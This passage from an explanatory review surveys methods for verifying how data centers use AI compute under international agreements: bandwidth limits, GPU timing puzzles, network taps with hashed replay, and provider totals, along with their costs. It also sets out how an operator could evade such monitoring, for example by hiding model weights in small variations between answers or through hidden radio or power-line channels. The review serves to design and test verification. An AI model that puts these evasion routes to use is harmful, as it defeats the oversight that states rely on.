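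For the inference hours, the verifier could instead make training impractical by limiting bandwidth. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits separated training from inference, as Scher and Thiergart's calculations for isolated pods had predicted. If the operator served users only from such pods, the verifier would have a physical reason to believe the inference label, but the operator would lose some freedom to move chips between training and inference.

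*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) studies what a verifier can learn by sending a GPU puzzles and timing the answers. A GPU that is busy with other work tends to return its answers late. The puzzles include large matrix multiplications, which occupy the same circuits as AI training, and calculations that need a lot of memory. Monfared and colleagues treat the timings as indications of use rather than proof.

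*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, discusses filling a machine's memory with random data and then requesting random pieces of it. While the data is there, the machine has no room for a model. The verifier also has to make sure the answers don't come from another machine, either by disconnecting the network or by timing the replies very precisely.

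### Recording traffic and replaying samples

Researchers have also proposed collecting evidence about the jobs themselves. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting network taps, devices that copy passing traffic, on every data link between a data center and the outside world. Together with the process in Cankaya's working paper, the system would work like this:

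1. The taps hash the traffic in small groups of packets and send the verifier only the hashes.
2. The operator stores the traffic itself and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which declared job.
3. The verifier picks hashes at random, possibly long afterwards.
4. The operator loads the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers inside the data center, along with the model and settings for the job.
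5. Computers trusted by the operator, the verifier and a third party each check the traffic against the hashes and repeat the computation. If they agree, they release a short verdict.

The operator must be sure that the taps don't leak secrets, and the verifier that they hash everything. Governments that distrust each other are unlikely to agree on a chip that both consider safe. The design avoids this problem with optical splitters, simple glass parts that duplicate a light signal. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier's tap sends out, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else left. Another part of the device overwrites the unused or freely chosen fields in each packet and sends packets on a fixed schedule, which removes places to hide messages.

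Replay works only if the computers can reproduce the original output. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that NVIDIA hardware can do this for inference without slowing down, as long as the software avoids operations whose order depends on which processor finishes first. The operator must record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model was divided among the chips, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. Replaying training is a separate problem, with the overhead described earlier.

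If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 0.1% of the records are false, a verifier who makes 3,200 checks has about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data center, so the share of records that must be checked falls as clusters grow. Cankaya also argues that the verifier needs only one detection to expose a state that is cheating in secret. This advantage shrinks if the state can blame a failed check on faulty hardware, so both sides need to agree on a procedure for investigating errors.

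The 0.1% is a share of outgoing traffic, not of compute, and a training run can use a great deal of compute while sending almost nothing out of the building. Suppose, as Cankaya and colleagues do, that each chip in the ledger serves 2,000 tokens per second during its inference hours and that each token takes up 200 bytes of traffic. The chips would then send out about 21.6 petabytes (PB) in 90 days. If the operator disguised a secretly trained one-terabyte model as ordinary answers, it would make up about one part in 21,600 of that traffic. The 3,200 checks would have only a 14% chance of hitting it, and the verifier would need about 70,000 checks to reach 96%.

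The manifest helps because it lets the verifier concentrate on large file transfers, so the operator would have to use the slower method of hiding the model among answers. But a model that stays in the data center never crosses the taps. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps on outside links prevent the removal of secret work's results but don't directly prevent the work itself.

They also name several other limits:

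- Nobody has yet tested the complete system.
- The verifier has to rule out every other way of communicating, such as hidden radio links or signals through the power lines.
- The design doesn't restrict secret messages coming in, which an operator could hide in users' requests.
- An operator can hide data in the small random differences between otherwise valid answers. At an estimated 0.1 bits per token, 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 Mbit/s, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

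Exact replay would close most of that last gap, since a valid answer would then have only one acceptable form.

Taps on the links inside a data center could record training directly, because they would capture the data that chips exchange at each step. But those links carry so much traffic that Cankaya expects either the taps would have to record random samples or the verifier would have to put one boundary around the entire training cluster.

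In either case, the verifier needs the ledger. Replaying samples can confirm that the declared jobs ran, but to show that nothing else ran, the verifier has to add up the chip time those jobs used and find that there was none left for others. Cankaya's working paper only briefly outlines this step, which it calls resource accounting, and leaves the details to other researchers' unpublished work.

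### Is a compute total enough?

Cankaya argues that to catch secret development or use, a verifier needs to know more than a model's total training FLOP or how a data center divides its compute between training and inference. The working paper lists rules that rival states might want, such as allowing only approved models, banning certain uses like fraud, and requiring AI systems to reason in language that people can read. The hardest violation to detect would be running an approved model for a banned purpose, because it could use as much compute as a permitted job and so would not show up in compute totals. Cankaya therefore wants evidence detailed enough to identify every forward pass.

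That is a good argument against using totals to enforce rules about what models do, but a much weaker one against using them to enforce a limit on training compute, where the total is what the rule restricts. Some rules need even less information. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier can check a limit on how many chips someone owns without knowing what the chips are doing. To check a rule about training alone, a verifier needs to establish how much compute went to other purposes, but not what each user asked a model.

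Simple totals are also practical because they can use records that cloud providers already keep. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) outlines an audit in which a provider estimates each customer's compute with the same hardware formula the European Commission uses, then checks the total against billed hours. If the provider can't measure utilization, it uses a default value. Ansari discusses a proposal for warnings when a customer reaches set fractions of a threshold, without anyone looking at the customer's code or data.

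As the ledger showed, a default utilization can't settle a close case. A provider's total can help find customers who may be near a threshold, but the verifier then needs more detailed evidence about those customers' jobs. A compute limit is also only a proxy for danger, as Scher and Thiergart acknowledge. They chose it for their analysis partly because the size of a training run sometimes indicates risk and existing rules use it.

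### Confidentiality, cost and time

| Method | What the verifier receives | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Provider totals | Chip-hours and estimated FLOP for each customer | Providers already collect most of the data |
| Current sensors | A trace of each monitored chip's current | Experiments |
| Outside taps with replay | Hashes, and a short verdict on each sample | Design, with some parts in commercial use |
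| Certificates signed by chips | Statements about each job and its compute | Limited versions exist, with unsolved security problems |

Provider totals expose the least about a customer's work. With taps and replay, the secret data never leaves the data center, but the verifier controls the computers that process it there. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter, so the evaluation room needs stricter protection than the data center around it. The hashes could also reveal data if each covered a single token, because the verifier would have only about 200,000 possible tokens to test. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by hashing at least ten tokens or 100 packets together.

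Outside taps are estimated to cost little. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that the devices would cost less than 0.01% of what the data center costs. Storing a year of traffic from 100,000 GPUs would take at most about 1,260 PB, or €22.5 million in hard drives, which Cankaya and colleagues put below 1% of the data center's cost. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that the parts for blocking other ways to get data out, such as radio signals, would cost less than 1% of the cluster. These figures don't include guards, inspectors or the computers for replay, and taps inside the data center would cost more.

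Certificates signed by the chips could be far more expensive. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, and calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews the quickest options because these need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chooses loyal employees.

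Cankaya's goal is a system that operators could add to existing data centers in weeks or months, for less than 10% of the hardware's cost and ideally less than 1%. Engineers would first have to build a complete prototype and test it against attacks. Taps can't recover traffic from before they were installed, so a verifier examining an earlier run would have to rely on whatever bills, logs and checkpoints the operator had kept.
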